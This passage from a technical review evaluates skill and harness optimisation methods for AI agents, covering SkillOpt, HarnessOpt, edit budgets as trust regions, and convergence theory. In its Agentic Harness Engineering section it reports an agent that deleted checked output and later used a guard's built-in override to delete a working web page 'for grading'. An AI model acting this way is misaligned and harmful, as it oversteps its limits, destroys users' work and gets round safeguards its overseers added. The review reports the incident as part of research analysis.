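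| Agent's model | SearchQA | Spreadsheets | ALFWorld | LiveMath | OfficeQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1 / 71.5 | 48.7 / 49.8 | 95.3 / 97.8 | 31.2 / 58.8 | 30.2 / 32.4 | 85.2 / 86.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8 / 66.9 | 51.6 / 66.2 | 71.8 / 81.3 | 30.3 / 55.7 | 18.4 / 15.5 | 80.4 / 82.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.3 / 73.1 | 47.5 / 73.3 | 100 / 100 | 41.2 / 63.2 | 32.1 / 30.4 | 90.9 / 92.5 |
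| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 / 76.3 | 61.5 / 79.4 | 100 / 100 | 54.0 / 66.0 | 40.2 / 45.3 | 90.3 / 91.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.8 / 79.0 | 76.2 / 79.7 | 100 / 100 | 64.8 / 73.6 | 72.2 / 76.2 | 91.2 / 94.2 |

SkillOpt-Lite scores higher in 23 of the 30 comparisons, ties in three and scores lower in four. Most of its advantage comes from LiveMath, where it leads by an average of 19 points, and spreadsheets, where it leads by 13. On the other four benchmarks, the average difference is between −0.1 and 2.4 points, small enough that another run could reverse some of the results.

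The SkillOpt scores in this table come from a rerun by Shen's team, and some differ from the scores Yang and colleagues published. The most doubtful comparison is GPT-5.5 on spreadsheets, where SkillOpt scored 76.2% in the rerun but 80.7% in its own paper. The published score would put it ahead of SkillOpt-Lite's 79.7%. However, that score matches a run with a constant edit budget, and the default setting scored 77.5% in the same paper, so the rerun may have been fair. The spreadsheet results for the smaller models are more reliable. The rerun matched the published 47.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and came within a point of the published score for GPT-5.4. SkillOpt-Lite beat SkillOpt by a wide margin on both models.

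On SearchQA, SkillOpt's published scores are seven to eight points higher than SkillOpt-Lite's for all four models that appear in both papers. But scores before optimisation were also higher in the SkillOpt paper, so the test conditions probably differed. Shen's team used more of the LiveMath and OfficeQA data for validation, which cut the test share from 70% to 60%, and ran OfficeQA offline. Their scores on these two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable with SkillOpt's published ones. This matters most for LiveMath, where SkillOpt-Lite has its largest lead.

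### HarnessOpt: extending the loop to code

HarnessOpt uses nearly the same loop but lets the coding agent edit harness files. It first runs all training tasks, and a diagnostic agent proposes structural changes, such as adding a missing tool, for a person to approve. Later rounds are automatic. The coding agent may edit only files on an approved list, and each new version has to compile and get through a five-task trial before full validation.

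Shen and colleagues report these scores on SpreadsheetBench, as fractions of tasks solved:

| What the optimiser edited | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting skill) | 0.299 | 0.282 | 0.399 | 0.374 |
| Skill, with SkillOpt-Lite | 0.662 | 0.733 | 0.794 | 0.797 |
| Harness only | 0.765 | 0.811 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Harness and skill | 0.776 | 0.826 | 0.851 | 0.858 |

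For every model, editing the harness alone did better than editing the skill alone. Adding the optimised skill to the new harness gained only one or two more points, perhaps because the two kinds of edit fixed some of the same failures.

Shen and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5.4-nano with both optimised (0.776) beat GPT-5.5 with SkillOpt (0.762). This shows how much a harness can matter, but GPT-5.5 reached 0.858 with both optimised. They chose spreadsheets for this experiment because, on most of the six benchmarks, the existing harness was already adequate or the optimiser changed little. Gains this large are unlikely to be typical.

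### One pass over all the traces

Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, removed the loop. They ran an agent once on 35 to 50 tasks per benchmark and gave the traces to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5. In one paragraph of instructions, they asked it to analyse the traces by any method it liked and write a skill file. The coding agent could not run the tasks again, and no validation followed.

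Across 24 logged sessions, the coding agent usually looked over the files, wrote short programs to compute statistics, and then used the statistics to choose which attempts to read. In one set of traces, it found that the agent being optimised had called a lookup tool 284 times, and that 123 of those calls were exact repeats. In another, the agent being optimised had invented an argument for an identity lookup in 16 of 50 attempts.

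Some failures are hard to see in any single trace. One simulated telecom customer had no service for two reasons, a fault on the device and an unpaid bill. The device fault was visible in individual attempts, and all three methods in the comparison produced skills that covered it. But no attempt in the collection had called the payment tool. Only the coding agent with access to all the traces wrote a rule about billing, and only its skill solved the task.

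The agent's model was GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off. Retail and telecom are simulated customer-service tasks. In the main comparison, every method used the same pool of tasks, though SkillOpt and GEPA could run new attempts on them. In a second comparison, those two also received separate validation tasks. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | One pass | SkillOpt | GEPA | SkillOpt, extra validation | GEPA, extra validation |
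|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 56.7 | 83.3 | 68.0 | 74.0 | not run | not run |
| Retail | 32.5 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 38.3 | 46.7 |
| Telecom | 19.2 | 39.2 | 25.8 | 17.5 | 44.2 | 15.8 |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3 | 51.3 | 38.7 | 60.7 | 48.0 | 56.7 |

With the same tasks, the single pass gained 16.6 points on average, against 10.9 for GEPA and 5.3 for SkillOpt. The three methods were nearly tied on retail, and GEPA was clearly better on spreadsheets. With extra validation tasks, GEPA also led on retail, and SkillOpt led on telecom.

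Each single pass cost about $1.60, or $6.40 for all four benchmarks, compared with totals of $8.40 for GEPA and $142.50 for SkillOpt. The saving is large only over SkillOpt, and GEPA was cheaper than the single pass on retail and spreadsheets. The $1.60 excludes the cost of collecting the traces. Excluding it is fair for a company that already logs its agent's work, but not for one starting from nothing.

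GEPA had a budget of 120 scored attempts, a small fraction of what Agrawal and colleagues used. Doubling the budget on telecom produced the same prompt, but Singh and colleagues did not report this check for the other benchmarks. The test sets were also small, at 40 or 50 tasks. The single-pass scores average three separately written skills, while each SkillOpt or GEPA score comes from testing one optimised prompt three times. An unlucky optimisation run could therefore have lowered either method's score.

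### Elaborate and simple pipelines compared

The methods differ in how much evidence they use for each edit and how many attempts they spend checking it:

| System | What the optimiser sees | Evaluations | What it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | A small batch of traces from one parent, with written feedback | 1,839 to 7,051 attempts per benchmark with Qwen3 8B | One prompt at a time |
| SkillOpt | Traces in groups of eight, plus notes on earlier edits | Four passes through the training tasks, plus validation | A few passages of one skill |
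| SkillOpt-Lite | Any trace in the current batch | Ten batches, plus validation | One skill, by small patches |
| HarnessOpt | Any trace in the batch, and the harness code | Training batches, a short trial and validation | Approved harness files |
| Meta-Harness | Code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate | About 60 harnesses, each on the search tasks | The whole harness program |
| HARBOR | Scores, costs and usage counters | Equivalent to about 3.5 runs of 89 tasks | A fixed list of switches |
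| Single pass | All 35 to 50 traces | None after collecting the traces | One skill file |

The best-supported approach is to let a coding agent choose what to read from the raw traces. Lee and colleagues tested this directly in a text-classification experiment, and the SkillOpt-Lite results are consistent with their findings.

These results are weaker evidence that SkillOpt's extra components are useless. Shen and colleagues call such machinery "largely redundant" as models improve, but SkillOpt-Lite removed the components and introduced a coding agent at the same time. Its results show that a coding agent in a short loop can match or beat a more elaborate pipeline that has no coding agent. They don't show how the coding agent would perform with some of those components added back, such as SkillOpt's comparison between passes, which seems to help on spreadsheets. Singh and colleagues likewise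 attribute their results to reading all the traces together, but they did not test the same coding agent on small batches.

Validation is harder to leave out. Unvalidated edits made the spreadsheet agent worse in Shen's pilot, while Singh's single pass improved the average on all four benchmarks without validation. A developer who writes one skill in a single unvalidated pass has a good chance of improving the agent, but can't tell whether that skill makes it worse. The developer can check with little effort by running the skill on tasks that the coding agent has not seen.

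SkillOpt-Lite and the single pass are simple only in the code around the optimiser. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot are themselves large harnesses, with their own prompts, tools and control loops, so both methods depend on a lot of existing engineering.

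## Limits on how far one edit may go

One round of optimisation can change a single sentence of a skill or replace the whole document. Meta-Harness lets its coding agent decide how much to change, while SkillOpt applies at most four edits at a time. Yang and colleagues give two reasons for a limit. A full rewrite can delete rules that were working or add instructions that conflict with them. Rewriting also makes the record of earlier edits less useful, because an edit that failed in one skill might work in a very different one.

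Yang and colleagues call their limit a "textual learning rate". Shen and colleagues compare it to a trust region, though a trust region in numerical optimisation is stricter.

### The classical trust region

A trust-region method builds a simple model of the function it is trying to improve, such as a straight-line approximation, and relies on that model only within a certain radius of the current point x. It finds the step p within the radius that should gain the most according to the model m. Then it evaluates the real function f at the new point and compares the two gains:

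ratio = actual gain / predicted gain = [f(x + p) − f(x)] / [m(x + p) − m(x)]

A typical rule rejects the step if the score falls. It halves the radius if the ratio is below 1/4, doubles it if the ratio is above 3/4, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

The discussion of zeroth-order methods used the hill f(x, y) = −(x − 1)² − (y + 2)². At the origin, the slope in the steepest direction is about 4.47, so a straight-line model predicts a gain of about 4.47 for every unit moved in that direction. The actual hill levels off and peaks after about 2.24 units.

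| Radius | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.4 | −2.6 | −0.12 | Reject the step, halve the radius |
| 2.5 | 11.2 | 4.9 | 0.44 | Accept the step, keep the radius |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.78 | Accept the step, double the radius |

With a radius of 5, the method steps over the top and lands lower on the far side. The poor ratio shows that the model is unreliable at that distance, so the method shrinks the radius until the model's predictions are roughly right.

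Reinforcement learning for language models uses a related limit on how much an update may change the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. The limit applies to the model's behaviour, however many weights the update alters. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a lower bound on the improvement from an update in terms of the change in these probabilities.

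### SkillOpt's edit budget

SkillOpt's optimiser model proposes additions, deletions and replacements to a skill, and when merging them it prioritises fixes for failures over lessons from successes. When ranking the edits, it is instructed to favour those that address widespread failures, fill gaps in the skill, apply generally and give concrete guidance. The edit budget starts at 4 and by default falls to 2 along a cosine curve, so later candidates differ from the current skill by fewer edits.

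The optimiser model sees the list of rejected edits only until the end of the current pass through the training tasks.

From the second pass onwards, each pass ends with a slower update based on comparing the previous and current skills on the same 20 tasks. This update writes guidance into a protected part of the skill that ordinary edits cannot change, and the guidance must also pass validation. The optimiser model separately keeps a "meta skill", its own notes on which kinds of edit have helped.

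The budget is much looser than a trust region because it counts edits, and one edit can be a word or several paragraphs. On OfficeQA, a single accepted update lengthened the skill from 145 tokens to 883, about six times its original length, even though the budget was in force. The other limits that Shen and colleagues list under the same heading also apply to text. SkillForge calls for minimal modifications, and SoftSkill caps a learned prefix at 32 tokens.

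SkillOpt also makes no numerical prediction to test, because it ranks edits by expected benefit without estimating how many points each should gain. Validation measures the actual gain, which determines whether the candidate is kept, but the next budget follows the same schedule whether the score rose or fell by 20 points.

A limit on how much an edit changes behaviour would need a measure such as the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the old skill and the new one. SkillOpt already collects this information on 20 tasks for its slower update, but does not use it to set the budget.

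### Do SkillOpt's controls help?

Yang and colleagues removed or changed these components, using GPT-5.5 as both the agent's model and the optimiser model. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved:

| Setting | SearchQA | Spreadsheets | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (budget falls from 4 to 2) | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| "Dynamic" budget | 85.8 | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| No budget | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
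| No list of rejected edits | 85.5 | 72.9 | 58.9 |
| No meta skill | 85.1 | 75.7 | 58.1 |
| No meta skill or slower update | 86.3 | 55.0 | 59.7 |

Every change lowered every score, which supports the default, but all the comparisons use the same default run. If that run happened to go well, every alternative would look worse.

Most of the losses are also small. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 280 spreadsheet tasks and 124 LiveMath problems. If those sizes are right, the agent solved five fewer tasks on each set without the budget. A single score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points on the spreadsheet tasks and 4.4 on LiveMath, before allowing for differences between optimisation runs.

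Yang and colleagues also tried different starting budgets:

| Budget | SearchQA | Spreadsheets | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 | 77.5 | 62.1 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 60.5 |
| 4 | 86.5 | 78.2 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 87.0 | 73.6 | 66.9 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 78.2 | 65.3 |

Scores show no clear trend across budgets, even though the largest budget allows 16 times as many edits as the smallest. The default budget is 4, so the row for that budget should describe the same configuration as the default row in the ablations. But its LiveMath score is 56.5% here and 61.3% in the ablations. This 4.8-point gap is larger than the 4.0 points apparently lost by removing the budget.

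In Yang and colleagues' experiments, some moderate edit budgets scored lower than no budget on two of the three benchmarks, although the paper concludes that any moderate budget beats having none. A budget of 8 scored 73.6% on spreadsheets, compared with 75.7% for no budget, and a budget of 4 scored 56.5% on LiveMath, compared with 57.3%. The effect of the schedule is no more predictable. On spreadsheets, a constant budget scored 80.7%, the cosine schedule 77.5% and a linear one 72.9%.

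The evidence for a budget is strongest on SearchQA. The score without one was 84.6%, below the lowest score of 85.1% in the sweeps over budgets, schedules and batch sizes, so unlimited editing may do a little harm there. SkillOpt's headline scores for GPT-5.5 on these three benchmarks match the best results from the sweeps, so they slightly overstate the default method's performance.

The only large effect is on spreadsheets, where removing both the meta skill and the slower update lost 22.5 points, or about 63 tasks. That is far more than noise in the test score could explain. It could still reflect one optimisation run that went badly, since the losses on the other two benchmarks were 0.8 and 1.6 points, and the table has no row with only the slower update removed. Even if the effect is real, it is not evidence for small steps, because the slower update adds guidance to the skill and its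 useful part is probably the comparison on identical tasks.

SkillOpt-Lite did well without most of these controls, but it also switched to a coding agent, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. It does not test unlimited editing either, because Shen and colleagues still tell the coding agent to write a small patch. Overall, the evidence gives developers little reason to tune the number of edits, and somewhat more reason to ask for changes that address a specific failure.

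### Predicting what an edit will fix

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) comes closest to the ratio test. In it, an optimiser model edits a coding agent's prompts, tools, memory and middleware (the code that runs between the agent's steps). For each edit, the model must record the failures that prompted it, their likely cause, the tasks it expects the edit to fix and the tasks the edit might break. In the next round, the program reruns all the tasks and compares the results with these predictions. Each edit is a separate entry in the version history, so the program can undo one that did not work without undoing the others.

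One series of edits dealt with an agent that finished a task, passed its own final check and then deleted the output while tidying up. The optimiser model added a rule against this to the prompt and a guard to the shell tool, which blocked commands that would delete checked files. It predicted these changes would fix four tasks. One of them, path-tracing, passed in the next round.

Later, the agent used an override built into the guard to delete a working web page, saying it was "leaving a clean repo for grading". The grader then got an error when it requested the page. The optimiser model removed the override for deletions of this kind and expected the change to fix, among others, two tasks involving git web servers and branches. Both passed in the next round, which was the best of the run.

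Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2, with GPT-5.4 in every role and two attempts per task. The success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0% on the same tasks the optimiser model had studied. They checked the optimiser model's predictions over nine rounds. In the table below, precision is the share of predicted changes that happened, and recall is the share of actual changes that the optimiser model had predicted.

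| Prediction | Precision | Precision by chance | Recall | Recall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The predicted fixes were right about five times as often as chance, but this baseline is too easy to beat because it covers all 89 tasks, most of which already pass and so can't be fixed. Judging by the figures, each round fixed about six tasks, when roughly a quarter of attempts were failing. Random guesses among the failing tasks might be right a fifth to a quarter of the time. The optimiser model still did better than that, but by a much smaller margin.

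Chance also affects the outcomes. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task and makes two attempts per round, then even without an edit, its score on that task will be higher than in the previous round 31% of the time and lower equally often. A prediction can therefore come true by luck, and a harmless edit can appear to have broken something.

The failure to predict damage matters more for the final score. An average round fixed about six tasks and broke five, so losses offset nearly all the gains. Over the nine rounds, 45 tasks got worse, counting repeats, and the optimiser model had predicted only five of these losses. This made its forecasts optimistic. It predicted that the two edits from the first round would fix 14 and 8 tasks, while the net gain from the whole run was equivalent to about six and a half tasks.

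A trust-region method would respond to forecasts this poor by taking smaller steps. Unlike SkillOpt, Lin's system tests its predictions, but it uses the comparison with actual results only to keep or undo past edits. It sets no limit on the size of the next edit, which the optimiser model chooses.

The experiments also suggest that the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Lin and colleagues took each part of the final harness and added it alone to the starting version. Twelve lessons in long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, a 1,364-line shell tool raised it by 3.3, and the new middleware raised it by 2.2. Adding 79 lines of new prompt lowered the score by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. Differences of this size on 89 tasks are uncertain, but a plausible reason the gains would not add up is that several parts made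 the agent repeat the same final checks and use up its time.

### Letting the last result set the next budget

*SkillAdam* (2026) does adjust the budget in response to results. Its name comes from Adam, a standard method for training neural networks that scales its steps according to the size of recent gradients. SkillAdam runs the old and new skills on the same batch of tasks and calculates the change in score δᵢ on each task i. The variance of these changes shows how unevenly the edit affected the tasks. A running average V, which gives weight β to its previous value, then sets the next edit budget:

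V = β V(previous) + (1 − β) Var(δ)

budget = max( minimum, ⌊ base × (1 − V/V_max) ⌋ )

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and V/V_max cannot exceed 1. If an edit helps some tasks and harms others, the next edit has to be smaller. Suppose the base budget is 8, the minimum is 1 and V_max is 0.8. Ignoring the running average, different results on ten pass-or-fail tasks would give these budgets:

| Effect of the last edit | Average change | Variance | Next budget |
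|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes 2 tasks, breaks none | +0.2 | 0.18 | 6 |
| Fixes 4, breaks 2 | +0.2 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Fixes 5, breaks none | +0.5 | 0.28 | 5 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Breaks all 10 | −1 | 0 | 8 |

The first two rows show the rule working as intended. Both edits gain the same amount on average, but the one that also breaks tasks leads to a much smaller budget. The other rows show a weakness, because an edit that fixes half the tasks and harms none reduces the budget, while one that breaks every task leaves it at the maximum. The variance measures how consistent the changes are, not whether they are good, whereas a trust region would shrink after any step that lowered the score. Random outcomes also raise the variance. On tasks that the agent solves half the time, two runs of the same skill would produce an expected variance of 0.5.

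The evidence for the adaptive budget comes from tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on DeepPlanning, a benchmark of shopping and travel-planning tasks. The full method averaged 28.3% across the two kinds of task, compared with 21.7% without the budget and 19.2% without either the budget or the memory of earlier problems. The agent attempted each of 60 shopping tasks and 60 travel tasks once. With the budget, it solved 27 shopping tasks instead of 25 and seven travel tasks instead of one. Most of the benefit therefore comes from six travel tasks, and another optimisation run could easily change that number.

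On five benchmarks with shorter tasks, *SkillAdam* reports scores 0 to 1.1 points above SkillOpt's published scores. Its advantage is clearer in token use. On DeepPlanning, it used 74 million tokens for optimisation, compared with 227 million for SkillOpt, though the experiment does not show how much of this saving came from the budget and how much from the memory.

### One change at a time

Another approach is to make every edit small and test it separately. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *MOSCOPT*, maintain a pool of skills and let the optimiser model add or delete one passage at a time. The program tries the proposed edits in turn on validation tasks and keeps the first that raises the score. There is no budget to tune. Replacing this editor with simple reflection on failures lowered the average over five benchmarks from 74.1% to 68.5%. The simpler version also lacked the memory of earlier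 edits, so edit size may not explain the drop.

*AtomSearch* (Tong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also changes one rule at a time. It links each edit to successful and failed attempts, a hypothesis about how the edit will change the agent's behaviour, and a description of the cases it should affect. Later proposals draw on statistics about which earlier edits repaired tasks and which broke them. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method beat SkillOpt on three of four tasks, including by 9.7 points on LiveMath. SkillOpt's final skills were 2.3 to 19.7 times as long in characters, so AtomSearch's would be easier for a person to check.

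Small edits make it easier to see which change caused an effect, but some changes help only in combination. For example, to pass a spreadsheet task, an agent may need to fill the whole target range and also write fixed values, because the grader can't read formulas. Adding a rule for only one of these might gain nothing, and a strict validation gate would then reject it. AtomSearch therefore keeps several versions of a skill and can extend one that is not the best so far. In 67% of its completed searches, the path to the best skill included a version that had not scored highest among those with the same number of edits. A search that kept only the top scorer after each edit would have abandoned those paths.

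## Does the search converge?

A search that accepts only improvements can't take detours like AtomSearch's, so it may settle on a skill even though better ones exist. Whether this counts as convergence depends on whether the word means that the search has stopped changing the skill, that it has found the best text available, or that the agent's true success rate has stopped rising.

A search can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. Under a strict validation gate, a skill that passes all 20 validation tasks will never change again, even if it fails a fifth of all other tasks. A search can also keep swapping one skill for another equally good one while the agent's success rate stays flat.

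### Classical rates and their assumptions

Zeroth-order methods have proven convergence rates on functions of numbers. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) studies methods that evaluate a function along random directions. They usually need at most n times as many iterations as methods that compute the gradient, where n is the number of variables. On smooth functions, the error of an accelerated version shrinks in proportion to n²/k², where k is the number of iterations. With noisy evaluations, the error shrinks in proportion to n/√k, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many iterations.

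*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) gives limits that no method can beat in the noisy case. In the table, d is the number of variables and ε is the allowed error. The figures omit constant factors.

| Information per iteration | Iterations needed | With d = 100, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A gradient | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Two evaluations | d/ε² | 10,000 |
| One evaluation | d²/ε² | 1,000,000 |

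The two evaluations must share the same random sample. For an agent, this would mean running two skills on the same tasks.

These proofs assume that the function is convex. When a score is being maximised, the equivalent assumption is that the landscape has a single hill, so any point that small moves can't improve is the best overall. A skill breaks this assumption when two of its rules help only in combination. The proofs also assume that small changes have small effects, but a small edit to text can have a large effect. Random directions eventually cover every variable, whereas an optimiser model favours edits that look plausible and may never propose the one that would improve the score.

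Text also has no natural value of d. If each token of a 900-token skill counted as one variable, the two-evaluation formula would give 360,000 iterations for an error of 0.05. SkillOpt made its gains with at most four accepted updates, so the formula is not useful for predicting how such runs behave.

### What a strict gate guarantees

The number of accepted edits can be bounded without assuming smoothness or convexity. Suppose there are m fixed validation tasks, each scored pass or fail, and the program stores the number c that the current skill passed. It accepts a candidate only if the candidate passes more than c tasks, and then stores the new number. Each accepted edit raises the stored number by at least one, and the number can't exceed m, so the program can accept at most m − c more edits. If the initial skill passes 12 of 20 tasks, the program can accept at most eight edits.

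The gate has to reject ties, or the program could alternate forever between two skills that both pass 12 tasks. With partial credit, the score could also keep rising by ever smaller amounts, so the gate has to require a minimum gain to limit the number of accepted edits. If each edit must add at least five percentage points, a skill at 60% can improve at most eight times. HarnessOpt has a minimum gain that depends on the number of validation tasks and is meant to filter out noise. But Shen and colleagues let it accept smaller gains when secondary, partial-credit scores improve, so this bound doesn't apply.

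The bound guarantees that the skill will stop changing, but not that the final version will be good. The search could stay at 12 of 20 forever if the optimiser model never produces anything better.

Under a stronger assumption, the search eventually finds the text with the best validation score. Suppose scores are exact, and in every round each text up to some maximum length has at least probability p of being the next candidate. The chance that the best-scoring of these texts has not appeared after T rounds is then at most (1 − p)^T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. The expected wait is at most 1/p rounds.

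That wait is useless in practice. If the best skill is 100 tokens long and the optimiser model has a 50% chance of writing each token correctly, p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the expected wait is about 10³⁰ rounds. Many other wordings would work just as well, so a good skill should turn up far sooner, but nobody can calculate how much sooner. The chance that the next candidate will be an improvement is a more useful measure. If that chance is 10%, ten candidates in a row will fail 35% of the time, so ten rounds without improvement are weak evidence that the search has finished.

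Noise in the candidates' scores does not affect the bound on accepted edits, as long as the program keeps the current skill's stored score. But a lucky score can block real improvements. If a skill with a true success rate of 60% passes 16 of 20 tasks, a skill with a true rate of 70% has only an 11% chance of passing more than 16.

Running the current skill again in every round avoids this problem but removes the guarantee that the search will stop. Suppose two skills each have a 50% chance of success on every task. In fresh runs on 20 tasks, the candidate scores higher than the current skill 44% of the time, so the program can keep swapping the two forever. Even a candidate with a true success rate of 45% would win about 32% of the time. Drawing new validation tasks in each round also removes the guarantee.

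### Theories of language feedback

The arguments so far do not account for the content of the traces, though the ability to use it is an optimiser model's main advantage over a classical method. Two papers from 2025 analyse how much an explanation can speed up a search.

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, describe a loop in which an evaluator compares each candidate with the current best, picks the better one and explains why. The optimiser model sees the explanations from all earlier rounds. Their convergence theorem replaces the text with a list of numbers z that has a score r(z). It assumes that r is smooth and that the slope is steep wherever the score is far below the best. Each piece of feedback acts as a direction that equals α times the true gradient on average, plus a random error with variance of at most σ² times the squared length of the gradient. With a suitable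 step size, each step multiplies the expected distance from the best score by at most

1 − (μ/L) × α²/(α² + σ²)

Here L limits how sharply the slope can change and μ measures how steep it must be. The formula does not include the number of variables. If L/μ is 10 and the feedback has no error, the distance falls by 10% per step and reaches 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. With the same L/μ but α = 1 and σ = 3, reaching 1% takes about 460 steps.

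The number of steps doesn't depend on the number of variables, d, only because the theorem assumes that each piece of feedback contains information about all of them. Lee, Boen and Finn also analyse a case where each piece reveals the slope along one randomly chosen variable, and the number of steps then grows in proportion to d. Feedback on an agent's trace usually identifies one or two faults, so it is probably closer to this case. The theorem also requires the error in the feedback to shrink along with the gradient near the best score. Real feedback may get worse there, because few failures are left to learn from.

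Lee, Boen and Finn contrast their result with zeroth-order methods, which they describe as slowing down exponentially with dimension, but they prove this only for grid search and for taking the best of N random points. With 20 variables, halving the expected error by random sampling takes about 1,000 times as many points, whereas Nesterov's zeroth-order methods usually need at most 20 times as many iterations as a gradient method. The advantage of good feedback over a good zeroth-order method is therefore much smaller than exponential. Lee, Boen and Finn present the theory as motivation and say that it gives no rigorous guarantee for text.

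Their experiments do show that the content of feedback can matter a great deal. A language model designed molecules, written as strings of characters, to bind to six proteins. The average score was 9.91 with full explanations, 8.17 when the model was told only which molecule was better, and 7.81 when the explanations were shuffled between molecules. Sampling many molecules with no feedback scored 8.13, so repeated revision was worthwhile only with relevant explanations.

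This seems to conflict with Melcer and colleagues' finding that wrong answers in the feedback did little harm to prompts. A likely reason is that general advice can improve a prompt, while a molecule needs specific changes. Feedback Descent also optimised prompts, beating GEPA in four of eight comparisons, but those experiments had no shuffled condition, so they can't resolve the apparent conflict.

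Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, measure the information in feedback more directly. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and reads written feedback, but never sees a score. In skill optimisation, the action would be to try a particular skill. A hidden "hypothesis", which is a full description of the problem, determines both the feedback and the score. The theory makes these assumptions:

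- The true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, and the agent can work out how well any action would score under a given hypothesis.
- The agent can check whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other.

Feedback then rules out hypotheses, and the difficulty of a problem depends on how quickly it does so. The measure of difficulty, called the transfer eluder dimension, is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which feedback on the earlier ones can still leave the next one's score uncertain. One example is a hidden chain of L reasoning steps with S options for each step:

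| Feedback | Difficulty grows as | With L = 5, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full solution | Constant | 1 |

A trace with an error message often shows roughly where the first wrong step occurred, so reading traces may similarly shorten the search compared with using scores alone.

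The paper's algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis consistent with the feedback. If one action is best under all remaining hypotheses, it takes that action. Otherwise, it tries the action that looks best under the most optimistic one. Over T rounds, the total score lost compared with always taking the best action grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the difficulty and a smaller factor. The average loss per round therefore tends to zero, but under this bound halving it can take 16 times as many rounds.

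SkillOpt and similar systems act on the diagnosis that the optimiser model finds most plausible, rather than keeping a set of rival explanations and testing them against each other. Xu, Nie and colleagues conjecture that simply prompting a model with the history has no comparable guarantee, because it may explore too little. Their practical version of HELiX samples several hypotheses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and beat ordinary step-by-step prompting at Battleship and Minesweeper. They acknowledge that current models may not propose varied and faithful hypotheses or score actions fairly.

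Evidence suggests that optimiser models only partly meet these assumptions. The model used by Lin and colleagues rarely predicted the damage its own edits would cause, and in Melcer's puzzle experiment a mistaken diagnosis led to a higher score. Optimisation can work when the assumptions fail, but these proofs give no reason to expect success in those cases.

### How real runs behave

Yang and colleagues take SkillOpt's one to four accepted updates per run as evidence that the validation gate blocks many harmful proposals. But some runs had few candidates. On LiveMath, all 35 training tasks fit into one batch, so four passes produced four ordinary candidates and about three from the slower updates. The gate accepted one. The run ended because it had used its four passes, and a fifth might have found another improvement.

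The limit on accepted edits did not stop these runs either. ALFWorld had 140 validation tasks, so even a skill that already solved 80% of them would have left room for 28 accepted updates, but SkillOpt accepted only two.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* found that separate runs can also end with skills of different quality. SkillOpt's batch-size experiment may show the same effect. The LiveMath training set has 35 tasks, so batches of 40, 56 and the whole set should all be equivalent. Their test scores were 61.3%, 56.5% and 53.2%, a spread of about ten problems out of 124. Noise in scoring could account for much of this spread, but either way, small differences between settings are not good evidence that one is better.

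The most useful curves for judging convergence show scores on test data that the search doesn't use. Yang and colleagues plot training, best validation and test scores after each of four passes on three benchmarks, and report that the validation and test scores moved together. This is some evidence that the search made real progress, but four passes are too few to show a lasting plateau.

Shen and colleagues plot the best validation score so far over ten batches. SkillOpt-Lite made large gains within two or three batches on LiveMath, and within one on spreadsheets with GPT-5.5. Several curves then flatten, and they describe this flattening as faster convergence than SkillOpt's.

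A curve of the best score so far can never fall, whatever happens to the skills. Suppose ten candidates all have a true success rate of 60%, and each runs once on 20 validation tasks. The best score so far will average 60% after one candidate, 69% after three and 76% after ten. The curve climbs quickly and then flattens, although all the candidates are equally good. SkillOpt-Lite's test scores show that many of its gains were real, but its best-score curves can't show when true performance stopped rising. They also end after ten batches, so they can't show what a longer search would do.

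Without a gate, the scores of successive prompts can swing widely. *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* reports an experiment with TextGrad on algebra problems in which GPT-4o-mini answered, GPT-4o wrote the edits, and every new prompt replaced the old one. With batches of five, validation accuracy in one run was more than 20 points higher at iteration 56 than at iteration 24. Batches of ten gave a smoother curve, but no batch size produced steady convergence. When each update used every training example, accuracy fell once there were more than 50 examples, well before they filled the model's context window.

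### Attempts to make the search more stable

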